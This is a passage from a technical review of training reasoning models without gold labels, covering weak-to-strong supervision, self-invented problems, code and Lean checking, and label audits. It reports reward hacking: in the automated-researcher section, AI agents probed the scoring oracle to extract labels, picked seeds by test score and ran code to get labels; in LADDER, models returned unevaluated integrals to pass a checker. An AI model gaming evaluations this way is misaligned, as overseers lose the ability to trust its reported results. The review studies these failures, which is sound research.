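| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with gold answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's rewards as well | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

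Math-Shepherd had reached 33.0%, just below this 34.0%, by training a different model on problems of every level. Most of the improvement was on the easy problems. The overall scores imply that about 260 of the 500 test questions were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard questions amounts to about three questions. Another learning algorithm, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, also reached 34.0% without using the hard questions. When Sun and colleagues added them, its accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%.

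The evidence is stronger for using the evaluators to choose among finished attempts. With a 34-billion-parameter model, a vote among 1,024 attempts, weighted by the evaluator's scores, reached 52.5% on MATH500, while an ordinary vote among 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%. The evaluator's advantage over an ordinary vote was larger on the hard problems. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs for each problem. On problems at the level of job interviews, 10.7% of the chosen programs passed every test, compared with 6.0% when the same model wrote a single program.

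### How much do hard labels add?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured what a model loses when it learns from easy questions instead of hard ones. Their measure, the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR), is

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three scores are for the same model on hard test questions, after it has learned from easy examples, hard examples, or none. If those scores are 58%, 60% and 50%, respectively, SGR is (58 − 50)/(60 − 50), or 80%.

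With Llama-2-70B, SGR was usually between 70% and 100% on school science, university subjects, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. Some of these tests used only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Hase and colleagues concluded that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. The examples did more than show the answer format, because trivially simple questions in the same format gave different results.

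Easy labels can even be the better choice. When the researchers assumed that hard labels cost twice as much, spending the same budget on easy ones usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. The same happened on the university questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. But easy labels helped less when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was wider. On university science and mathematics, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

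SGR and PGR start from different baselines, so the same result can look better on one than on the other. Suppose the strong model in the earlier example, with scores of 60%, 70% and 80%, would have scored 68% without training. PGR is still 50%, but the weak labels have added only 2 of the 12 points available. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because it often did much better than a trained weak one.

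Later work is less optimistic about large jumps in difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups. The benefit shrank as the gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

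Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with these estimates. This may explain part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, because questions that people find easy can include many that models find hard. The human measures are arguably more relevant to supervision, since they indicate which questions people can label.

How well training on easy problems transfers to hard ones also depends on the training method. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, on its planning tasks, training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method except plain imitation. GRPO transferred best. Accuracy still fell as the plans got longer and more complex.

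### Weak teachers for reasoning models

Burns and colleagues' students learned short labels. A reasoning model can also learn from a weaker model's full written solutions, as Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, showed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate solutions by two much smaller models. Before this training it scored 60.2% on MATH500, and reinforcement learning with gold answers raised it to 80.2%. Imitating the weaker models gave:

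| Solutions used for training | Teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (scores 32.2%) | Teacher with 1.5 billion parameters (scores 59.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Only those with correct final answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, weak teachers recover close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. On MATH500, that figure comes from the 79.0% in the table, which depends on filtering the solutions with gold answers. Without the filter, the same teacher recovers 58% of the gains.

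The results with the smaller teacher show why the baseline matters. Training on all its solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. Yuan and colleagues' formula still gives a recovery of 41% because it measures from the teacher's score, as PGR does. Measured from the untrained student's score, the recovery is −41%.

Wrong solutions from a better teacher could still help. The student reached 70.2% when it trained only on the larger teacher's solutions with wrong final answers, so it must have learned something besides the answers. How the teacher reasoned seems to have mattered more than its accuracy or size. Both small teachers had been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's student scored 71.2%, while the student of a 32-billion-parameter teacher without that training scored 67.2%. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that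 poor labels harm a model less after it has learned to imitate full reasoning.

Filtering out incorrect solutions mattered less when the teacher was good. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.6% when trained on all the solutions from a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 83.8% when trained on only the correct ones. Other researchers also try to improve the labels before training on them. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of a weak teacher's labels to trust, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects useful subsets of noisy step labels for process reward models in biology.

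### Copying the improvement instead of the teacher

Imitating a weaker teacher can make a student model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, and its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Training the student to match the teacher's token probabilities lowered the student's score to about 50%.

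Feng and colleagues instead transferred what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. They gave each token v the reward

r(v) = log π_after(v) − log π_before(v)

where the two probabilities come from copies of the teacher saved after and before its reinforcement learning. The reward has the same form as the implicit process rewards described earlier.

Suppose a teacher model expands 2(3x − 7) correctly as 6x − 14 in 10% of cases and wrongly as 6x − 7 in 80%. After reinforcement learning, it writes the correct line in 40% of cases and the wrong one in 50%. A stronger student already writes the correct line in 90% of cases, so imitating the teacher would make it worse. If the student is instead rewarded with the log of the teacher's new probability divided by its old one, the correct line earns log(0.4/0.1) = +1.39 and the wrong line log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. This reward moves the student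 towards the correct line even though the teacher still writes the wrong one more often.

With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 56.7% to 63.1% on AIME 2024 and from 40.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B, which also started well ahead of the teacher, improved from 72.5% to 77.6% and from 65.6% to 68.8% on the same tests. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs. The student's training used no gold answers, but the teacher's reinforcement learning did. In an idealized version of that reinforcement learning, the log-ratio equals the teacher's original reward up to a scale factor and a per-problem constant. The two saved copies therefore store a reward based on gold answers, which the student's training reuses.

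The stored reward is unreliable on text that neither copy of the teacher is likely to write. Feng and colleagues got better results when they limited the student's training outputs to 2,000 tokens rather than 6,000, perhaps because the small teacher's judgments became less reliable later in a long solution. A higher reward also didn't always mean higher accuracy.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, kept checking the student's attempts with a program and used the weak teacher only to speed up learning. If g is the update to the student's token scores that the program's reward calls for, and d is the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the teacher, the method uses

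g + λ · (d · g) · d

This enlarges the part of g that lies along d, whether g points with or against the teacher's change. For example, if g = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the update becomes (6, 4). If g is zero, the new update is also zero, so the teacher's change can't move the student by itself. The student reached its teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than GRPO and then surpassed it. The method saves computation but doesn't reduce the need for gold answers or tests.

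### AI agents as weak-to-strong researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to automate research on the weak-to-strong problem using nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the models' task was to predict which chatbot replies people preferred.

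Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods, with a PGR of 75%, kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted patterns in the student's internal representations. For instance, it favoured examples whose neighbours had the same label.

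The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could submit unlimited predictions and receive a PGR score each time. The test set therefore helped them choose their methods. Some worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others trained with many random seeds and used the best-scoring model to train the next one. In the programming task, some agents ran the code to get the labels, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.

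Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not used to develop them. The best method also worked in mathematics and programming, while the other worked only in mathematics. A third method, which had a PGR of 78% on the small models, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's production training, a gain within the noise. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the large model's own preferences well enough for the method to correct the weak labels.

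In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic again chose problems where a benchmark could measure success. Its researchers cited the danger that people might not notice an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

### Where people's answers remain

These designs use gold answers at different points:

| Study | Before the student's training | During it | For scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
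| Burns and colleagues | To train the weak supervisor | None | To train the ceiling and test the student |
| Sun and colleagues | To train the evaluator on easy problems | To reward attempts at easy problems | To choose saved copies and test them |
| Yuan and colleagues | In the teacher's reinforcement learning | To filter solutions, in the best version | To train the ceiling and test the student |
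| Feng and colleagues | In the teacher's reinforcement learning | None | To test the student |
| Park and colleagues | In the teacher's reinforcement learning | To reward the student's attempts | To test the student |
| Wen and colleagues | To train the weak teacher | None directly | To score every submission and train the ceiling |

Gold labels used for scoring can also influence the methods a good deal. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which tests weak-to-strong reward models on new kinds of preferences, specifies that the ceiling model is for evaluation only. But training that model requires gold labels for the hard task, so nobody could calculate PGR without them.

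### Do weak models make human mistakes?

The main objection to the experiment, which Burns and colleagues raised themselves, is that a small model may be a poor substitute for a person judging superhuman work. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may be very good at predicting human mistakes, but they have had much less practice predicting a small model's. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the experiment, and this trend could therefore reverse with human supervisors. A more capable student might learn to give the answer a person would approve of, and the labels would reward it for doing so.

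The student's pretraining data may also have included human answers to questions like those in the language tasks, but no such answers exist for work that people have never been able to do.

Burns and colleagues partly address this second point by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without any labels. The newer models did far better than AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out abilities even when pretraining contained no examples of the answers. However, people recognize objects well, so the experiment doesn't test superhuman work.

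To study human-like errors, Burns and colleagues simulated supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to imitate. Student models outperformed their supervisors by less when the errors were easy to imitate, which supports the objection. The confidence method could still help in those cases, so the problem may be treatable. The researchers also suggested having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models, which would test real human errors while adults could still check the answers.

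Sun and colleagues' approach avoids the unreliable labels because people judge only what they can judge well. But on easy problems, the correct answer and the answer a competent person would approve of are nearly always the same, so it's impossible to tell from the labels which of the two the evaluator has learned to recognize. The difference matters on hard problems. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They could test only questions that people had reliably labelled, so their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

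Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of failure more directly. They built datasets in which another feature stood out more than truth, datasets with unbalanced training examples, and datasets with questions that had no well-defined answer. They tried easy-to-hard methods, methods that use no outside labels, and combinations of the two. Some combinations did better than the individual methods, but no technique worked reliably on any of the three challenges.

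## Can program execution and formal proof supply the labels?

Voting models, trained verifiers and weak teachers can all repeat the mistakes of the model they label for. A Python interpreter evaluates 2 × (3 × 14 − 7) as 70 even if every model expands the bracket wrongly. When a program can run the task or a proof checker can verify it, the label needs neither a gold answer nor a model's judgment. But somebody still has to translate the question into a program, a test or a formal statement, and most of the problems start in that translation.

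### Programs that come with their own answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model on problems that it made up itself. Each problem concerns a short program, an input and the resulting output:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier programs and writes a different one, with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives two different outputs.
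3. The system hides one part of the problem, and the same model tries to supply it.
4. Python checks the result, and the model receives rewards for both the proposal and the solution.

Suppose the program doubles every number in a list and drops any result above 10. For the input [3, 7, 4], Python returns [6, 8]. The model may have to predict that output from the program and the input, or find an input from the program and the output. In the second task, [3, 4] earns full reward although the original input was different, because it also produces [6, 8] when Python runs the program.

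In the remaining type of task, the model sees examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so Zhao and colleagues add a short description of what the program should do. They also hold back half the examples to catch programs that merely list the outputs for the examples shown.

The reward for proposing a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. If all or none succeed, the reward is zero. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875. This pushes the model to propose problems it can solve only occasionally, and the label stays correct however hard the problems get.

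The team compared the results with those of models that other groups had trained on human-made problems. The scores below give equal weight to programming and mathematics:

| Starting model | No training | Best result with human-made problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2% | 44.3% | 50.4% |

The paper reports a lead of 1.8 points over earlier models (50.4% against 48.6%), but the two models compared had different starting points. When training started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, 57,000 human-made mathematics problems still worked better than Absolute Zero. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points with Absolute Zero and 4.5 with human-made problems. Some of each gain may also come from tidier output, as in other experiments on these models.

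The "zero" in the name refers to training problems. People supplied only one, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the researchers think the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned to program from human code, and people wrote the interpreter and the rules for valid problems. Yang and colleagues likewise note that execution and formal proof in general may depend on references, rules or environments that people created. Execution also labels only the result, so a reward for correct outputs does not discourage worrying reasoning. The Llama model occasionally wrote such reasoning, which led the researchers to call for safety training.

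### Inventing problems without a way to answer them

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also has a model invent its own problems, but in ordinary mathematics, where no interpreter supplies the answer. One copy of a base model, the challenger, writes questions, and a second copy, the solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which is why He and colleagues group R-Zero with the majority-vote methods.

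The challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. A question on which half the answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine in ten agree earns 0.2. The solver then trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers out of ten.

This creates a conflict that Absolute Zero avoids. Split votes give the solver the most to learn from, but they are also the votes most likely to be wrong. As the challenger improves, it finds more questions of this kind. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's, and the labels got worse as well:

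| Source of the reference answers | Round 1 | Round 3 | Last round measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 63% (round 3) |
| Gemini | 71% | 49% | 42% (round 4) |

Both rows describe labels from R-Zero with a 4-billion-parameter model. Both referees found a steep decline in label accuracy, but the referees were themselves models and their figures differ, so the exact level is uncertain.

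Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) later trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a similar way in *Learning What to Practice*. They measured label accuracy against reference answers that a much stronger model proposed and people then verified and corrected. Accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

Falling label accuracy doesn't fully explain when training fails. Huang and colleagues found that the smallest model they trained with R-Zero, at 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, when about 71% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when fewer than half were right by Gemini's count, and got worse in the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also makes a model's outputs less varied and amplifies its biases. Wilson and colleagues' work on majority votes suggests that the errors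 may also have become systematic, but neither team measured this in R-Zero.

Wei and colleagues tried to slow the decline with a method called DiagEvo. A separate model compares an attempt that disagreed with the vote with one that agreed, and records the cause of the difference, such as failing to check whether a solution is allowed. The challenger then writes questions that target the recorded causes. A filter drops any question whose leading answer has less than 1.6 times the votes of the runner-up.

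On the fifth-round questions where the simpler method's labels were 65% accurate, targeting raised accuracy to 72%, and the filter raised it to 75%. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and slipped to 71.4% by the seventh. With the filter but without targeting, the score peaked at 69.5% in the third round, so targeting added two rounds of improvement. The method also used gold answers to 600 validation questions to choose which saved copy of the model to keep.

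R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero in Huang and colleagues' comparison on seven mathematics benchmarks, even though Absolute Zero trained on correct labels. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 49.9% with R-Zero and 46.4% with Absolute Zero, and Qwen3-8B-Base reached 53.7% and 52.7%, respectively. But R-Zero trained on mathematics questions and Absolute Zero on predicting programs, so R-Zero's closer match to the test may have mattered more than label quality. Labelling the same set of invented questions with each system's method would separate the two effects.

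### Checking an integral without solving it

Some mathematics problems have answers that are hard to find and easy to check by calculation. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, used integration, where the task is to find a function F whose rate of change is a given function f. If F is right, its change across any short interval equals the area under f there:

F(c + 0.05) − F(c − 0.05) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from c − 0.05 to c + 0.05

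The program picks five random values of c between −10 and 10, calculates both sides, and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than 1% at every value. Nobody needs to know F in advance, so a model can write as many practice problems as needed.

The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B ten integrals and had it generate about 500 variants of each, most of them intended to be easier. Training on the variants raised its accuracy on 100 other integrals from 1% to 82%. The starting score was low because the researchers had chosen problems that GPT-4o could solve and this model couldn't. Training on the ten original problems alone never raised accuracy above 3%, because the model almost never solved one.

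About 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable. A majority vote can still give such a problem a label, which will be wrong, whereas every attempt fails the numerical check, so the problem only wastes computation.

However, the check accepted some answers it should have rejected. Early in the work, models learned to return the original function with an integral sign in front of it. That expression equals the right answer, so it passes any numerical comparison, and the researchers had to write filters to reject it. The 1% tolerance also lets some wrong answers pass. For f(x) = 2x, the right answer is x². The wrong answer x² + 0.01x has an error of 0.5%/|c| at a test point c, so it passes at every point more than 0.5 from zero. Five random points all meet that condition 77% of the time. A model is unlikely to produce this particular answer by chance, but reinforcement learning is good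 at finding answers that a checker wrongly accepts.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model in the same way raised its score from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying test of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained it on variants of each test question it had missed, which raised its score to 90%. They counted a question as solved if any answer during the 100 steps of this extra training passed the numerical check, so the 90% isn't comparable with a model's score on a single attempt.

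### Letting code influence the vote

Most mathematics questions don't come with a check like this, but a model can often write one. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second model turns the calculations in each attempt into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the attempt's answer, that attempt gets extra votes. The number of votes is

w = 1 + (ω − 1) · v

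where v is 1 for a confirmed attempt and 0 otherwise, and ω is typically 5. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

In the fraction problem, nine attempts ended in 7 and four in the correct answer, 14. If the code confirms two of the four, 14 gets 12 votes and beats 7, which has nine. If the code also wrongly confirms one of the nine, 7 gets 13 votes and wins.

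Such mistakes are common. Python runs the program exactly, but a model has to write it, and the small verifier in the main experiment judged only about 73% of attempts correctly. Counting only confirmed attempts was therefore less reliable than giving them extra weight. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 15.8% with ordinary votes, 18.3% when the verifier judged attempts without running code, and 20.8% when it ran code, so execution accounts for about half of the improvement. On MATH500, the gain over ordinary votes was only 1.6 points.

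The method helped much more on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model translated its solutions into logical constraints, and Z3, a program that solves such constraints, checked them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas training on votes alone lowered it to 48.6%. Z3 can solve these puzzles on its own, so they are a convenient test of the method but don't require it.

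### What a proof checker checks

Code can confirm that 14 satisfies the equation in the fraction problem, but showing that no other number does takes a proof, because testing numbers one at a time can't rule out all the others. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem formally and gives a proof, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions or theorems already proved. The core program would reject a proof that replaced 2(3x − 7) with 6x − 7.

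Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, so its output can serve as a reward without a gold answer or a grader. DeepSeek, by contrast, needed experts' scores to train the model that graded its informal proofs. However, Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they intend to finish later. The file still compiles, with a warning, so a reward program that doesn't check for the warning would give credit for a missing proof.

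Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, used Lean this way. The company trained a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement and learned from the ones that Lean accepted. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

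Mistranslations do little harm in this kind of training. A mistranslation produces a different problem, and Lean still labels every proof of that problem correctly. The translation has to be faithful only when someone wants the answer to the original question, which is probably why people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

Writing proofs in Lean used to be very slow. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that mathematicians skip steps readers find obvious and build on centuries of published results, but a Lean proof must include every step, and only a small part of that literature has been formalized. People had expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but in 2026 dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

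In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a larger example, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof fills up to 15,000 pages across about 500 articles. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Axiom's system also leads Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems, with 264 solved.

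These projects formalized known theorems, so they show that agents can write very long formal proofs, but not that Lean's labels can train a model in every branch of mathematics. Still, they weaken the old objection that formal checking is too laborious to use beyond competition problems. Someone who trusts Lean can skip the 15,000 pages, but still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions of the groups it lists.

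### Passing the check and being wrong

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests are [3, 7, 5], [2, 9] and [4]. Its program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it reaches a larger one. The program returns 7, 9 and 4, so it passes every test and earns full reward. For the list [−5, −2], it returns 0, which isn't in the list.

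The tests ran correctly but left out negative numbers. If tests for many other tasks leave them out too, training will reward the same careless habit each time.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, by a factor of 80. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. Tests can also be too strict. Software developers who reviewed tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, for OpenAI in 2024 judged that the tests for 61% of the tasks might reject valid solutions. Both figures are for benchmarks, which usually get more scrutiny than training data.

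Formal statements can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose someone enters the fraction problem into Lean and declares every number to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's division then rounds down, so 2/5 is 0. With x = 4, the denominator 3x − 7 is 5, and 4/5 also rounds down to 0. Lean will accept a proof that 4 solves the equation, and the proof is valid for the equation as entered. Declaring the numbers to be rational fixes the error, but only someone who knows what the problem meant can recognize it.

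*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that in miniF2F, a widely used collection of formal competition problems, more than half of the formal statements differed from their versions in ordinary language. Some differences were simplifications, so the share of seriously wrong statements is lower. But researchers had used the collection for years, and a model's unreviewed translations could easily be worse.

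A check also doesn't establish which problems are worth solving. Absolute Zero rewards a proposed program for being difficult, whether or not anyone could use it. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a challenger without guidance made a question longer by adding a story but no new mathematics. Lean will likewise accept endless true statements of no interest to mathematicians. In Axiom's project, people had chosen the theorem decades earlier.

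### Tasks with nothing to run

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero would be hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue. Program execution and formal proof have the same limit. Neither can show whether a legal argument is fair or whether a history essay gives the right weight to its evidence. Code can check the arithmetic in a medical recommendation but not whether the treatment suits the patient. Some decisions can eventually be judged by their results, but a city may wait ten years to learn whether its transport plan worked, and even then nobody will know how the alternatives would have turned out.

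He et al. describe two methods that use ordinary text to replace human grading with a comparison that a program can make. RPT rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of an existing document, and DuPO rewards an output from which the model can reconstruct the original input. In RPT, though, the document's author has in effect supplied the answer, so a good prediction may repeat the author's mistakes. DuPO can reward a translation for preserving the information in a sentence, but a clumsy translation may preserve it just as well as a graceful one.

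## How can label quality be checked when there is no gold answer?

Researchers nearly always measure the success of label-free training against gold answers, so they test it on tasks that already have those answers, where developers need it least.

Researchers often use gold answers to make decisions about the training method as well. He et al. found that training collapsed within 180 steps when labels came from votes among 32 attempts and within 220 steps with 16 attempts, but lasted for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. They recommend eight, and chose this number, the sampling temperature and the batch size by tracking label accuracy and benchmark scores, which both require gold answers. Other teams used gold answers to decide when to stop training or which saved copy of the model to keep.

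Someone training on unanswered questions could copy these settings, but not the stopping points, because models collapse at very different times.

Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating feedback quality separately from the model's ability. A benchmark score measures only ability, and a model can improve for a while when trained on labels that are mostly wrong.

### Signals that need no answer key

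Developers can still follow several signals during training:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among attempts | Labels that depend on a lucky sample | A mistake that most attempts share |
| The model's confidence | Problems on which the model wavers | Confident mistakes |
| Length and repetition of outputs | Padding, or reasoning cut short | Wrong answers of ordinary length |
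| Drift from the original model | How much training has changed the model | Whether the change is an improvement |
| A separate verifier's score | Mistakes the verifier can recognize | Mistakes it accepts |
| Program execution or formal proof | Failed tests and invalid proofs | A faulty test or formal statement |

Agreement can fail completely as a check on label quality. In one experiment, He and colleagues took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times on those votes. Agreement reached 100%, while accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC fell to zero. Agreement also rose quickly towards 100% in the team's 32-problem runs, which did not collapse, so a developer who saw only agreement couldn't have told the two outcomes apart.

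Combining signals may not help if they all improve during a failure. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested eleven label-free signals on encoders, which are networks that turn data into numerical representations. Training runs known to have declined scored better than healthy runs on eight of the eleven signals at every checkpoint after the decline began. Encoders are not reasoning models, but the test is worth adapting for them. Researchers could make a reasoning model fail on problems with gold answers and see which signals detect the failure before relying on those signals elsewhere.

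### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. also deliberately trained models on majority votes until they collapsed, and recorded how many steps each one lasted. This number, the *Model Collapse Step*, is meant to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with gold answers. Across seven models from three families, those that lasted longer gained more on AIME 2024. The number predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@1 and pass@256 did.

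The measure also takes less compute than training with gold answers. With settings chosen to hasten collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The team estimates that these runs took 1.19 billion tokens, about 18% of the 6.66 billion for training all seven with gold answers. However, the step counts fall into two clusters, and much of a strong correlation could come from the gap between them. It is less certain that the measure can rank models of similar strength.

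Calculating the Model Collapse Step requires gold answers, although the paper says it does not. He et al. define it as the step at which *reward accuracy*, the share of attempts that get the same reward from the vote as from the gold answer, falls below 1%. The rewards used in the run do not require gold answers.

In the earlier example with eight attempts, the vote chose 12, but the gold answer was 15. The four attempts ending in 12 and the two ending in 15 got the wrong reward. The other two would get 0 under either answer, so reward accuracy was 25%, which can't be calculated without the gold answer.

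A stricter standard appears in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which calls a monitor label-free only if no failure label enters any computation, including the choice of threshold. The Model Collapse Step doesn't meet it. (Even that definition assumes a collection of trusted successful runs, and somebody has to have established that they succeeded.)

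A program may be able to detect collapse without an answer key by measuring how often the model's attempts at a problem agree. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only when almost every attempt gets the wrong reward, which in practice means that the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Agreement is then close to 100%. On problems known to be far too hard for the model, near-total agreement would be a good sign of collapse. He and colleagues did not test this method, and it would raise false alarms on problems the model was learning to solve. A developer could also estimate reward accuracy from gold answers to a few hundred of the problems.

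This dependence on gold answers may not matter much in practice, because anyone who wants to predict the gains from training with them presumably has some. The measure saves computation, but a developer without an answer key can't use it to check whether the labels are any good.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check is to draw some labels at random and have experts examine them. Suppose they check 600 labels and find 60 errors. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the 95% margin of error is

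1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 600) = 0.024

so the true rate is probably between 7.6% and 12.4%. The size of the full dataset hardly matters. A sample of 600 is about as informative for 26 million labels as for 26,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

If the experts find no errors in 300 labels, the true error rate could still be above zero. But if it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At ten minutes a label and $40 an hour, checking 600 labels would cost $4,000, a small fraction of the cost of labelling a whole training set.

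An average error rate can hide the errors that do the most harm. Two sets of labels may both have an error rate of 10%, one because of scattered mistakes and the other because the labeller rejects long solutions. Wilson and colleagues' experiments suggest that the second set would do far more damage, because its errors all push the model in the same direction. The 60 errors are worth reading one by one. If 40 of them involve the same kind of step, that pattern matters more than the 10% error rate.

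Rare error patterns are harder to catch. Suppose 1% of the problems involve an unusual technique and the labeller gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 300 labels will include three of these errors on average, but about one sample in twenty will include none. Auditors can sample each type of problem separately, but they would have to identify the right types beforehand, and checking 300 labels for each of 20 types would mean checking 6,000 labels.

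The arithmetic further assumes that the auditors are right. If e is the true error rate, c the share of wrong labels that auditors catch, and f the share of correct labels that they reject by mistake, the rate they report will be about

c·e + f·(1 − e)

If 10% of labels are wrong (e), and reviewers catch 50% of the errors (c) but also flag 5% of the correct labels (f), they will report an error rate of 9.5%. That is close to the true rate even though they missed half the errors and nearly half of the labels they flagged were correct. Reviewers who can't recognize any errors will find none in a sample of 300 labels, however bad the labels are. The margin of error doesn't account for these mistakes, because it covers only the chance involved in which labels were sampled.

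If auditors leave out the items they can't judge, the audit can't establish the error rate for the whole set. Suppose they set aside 30% of the sample and find errors in 2% of the rest. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%, before allowing for sampling error. Labels on the excluded items are probably wrong more often than the others, but the audit can't show how much more often.

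### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers could ask models from several companies to check the labels. The models' agreement is good evidence that a label is correct only if they tend to make different mistakes, and recent studies suggest that they often make the same ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies would predict:

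similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

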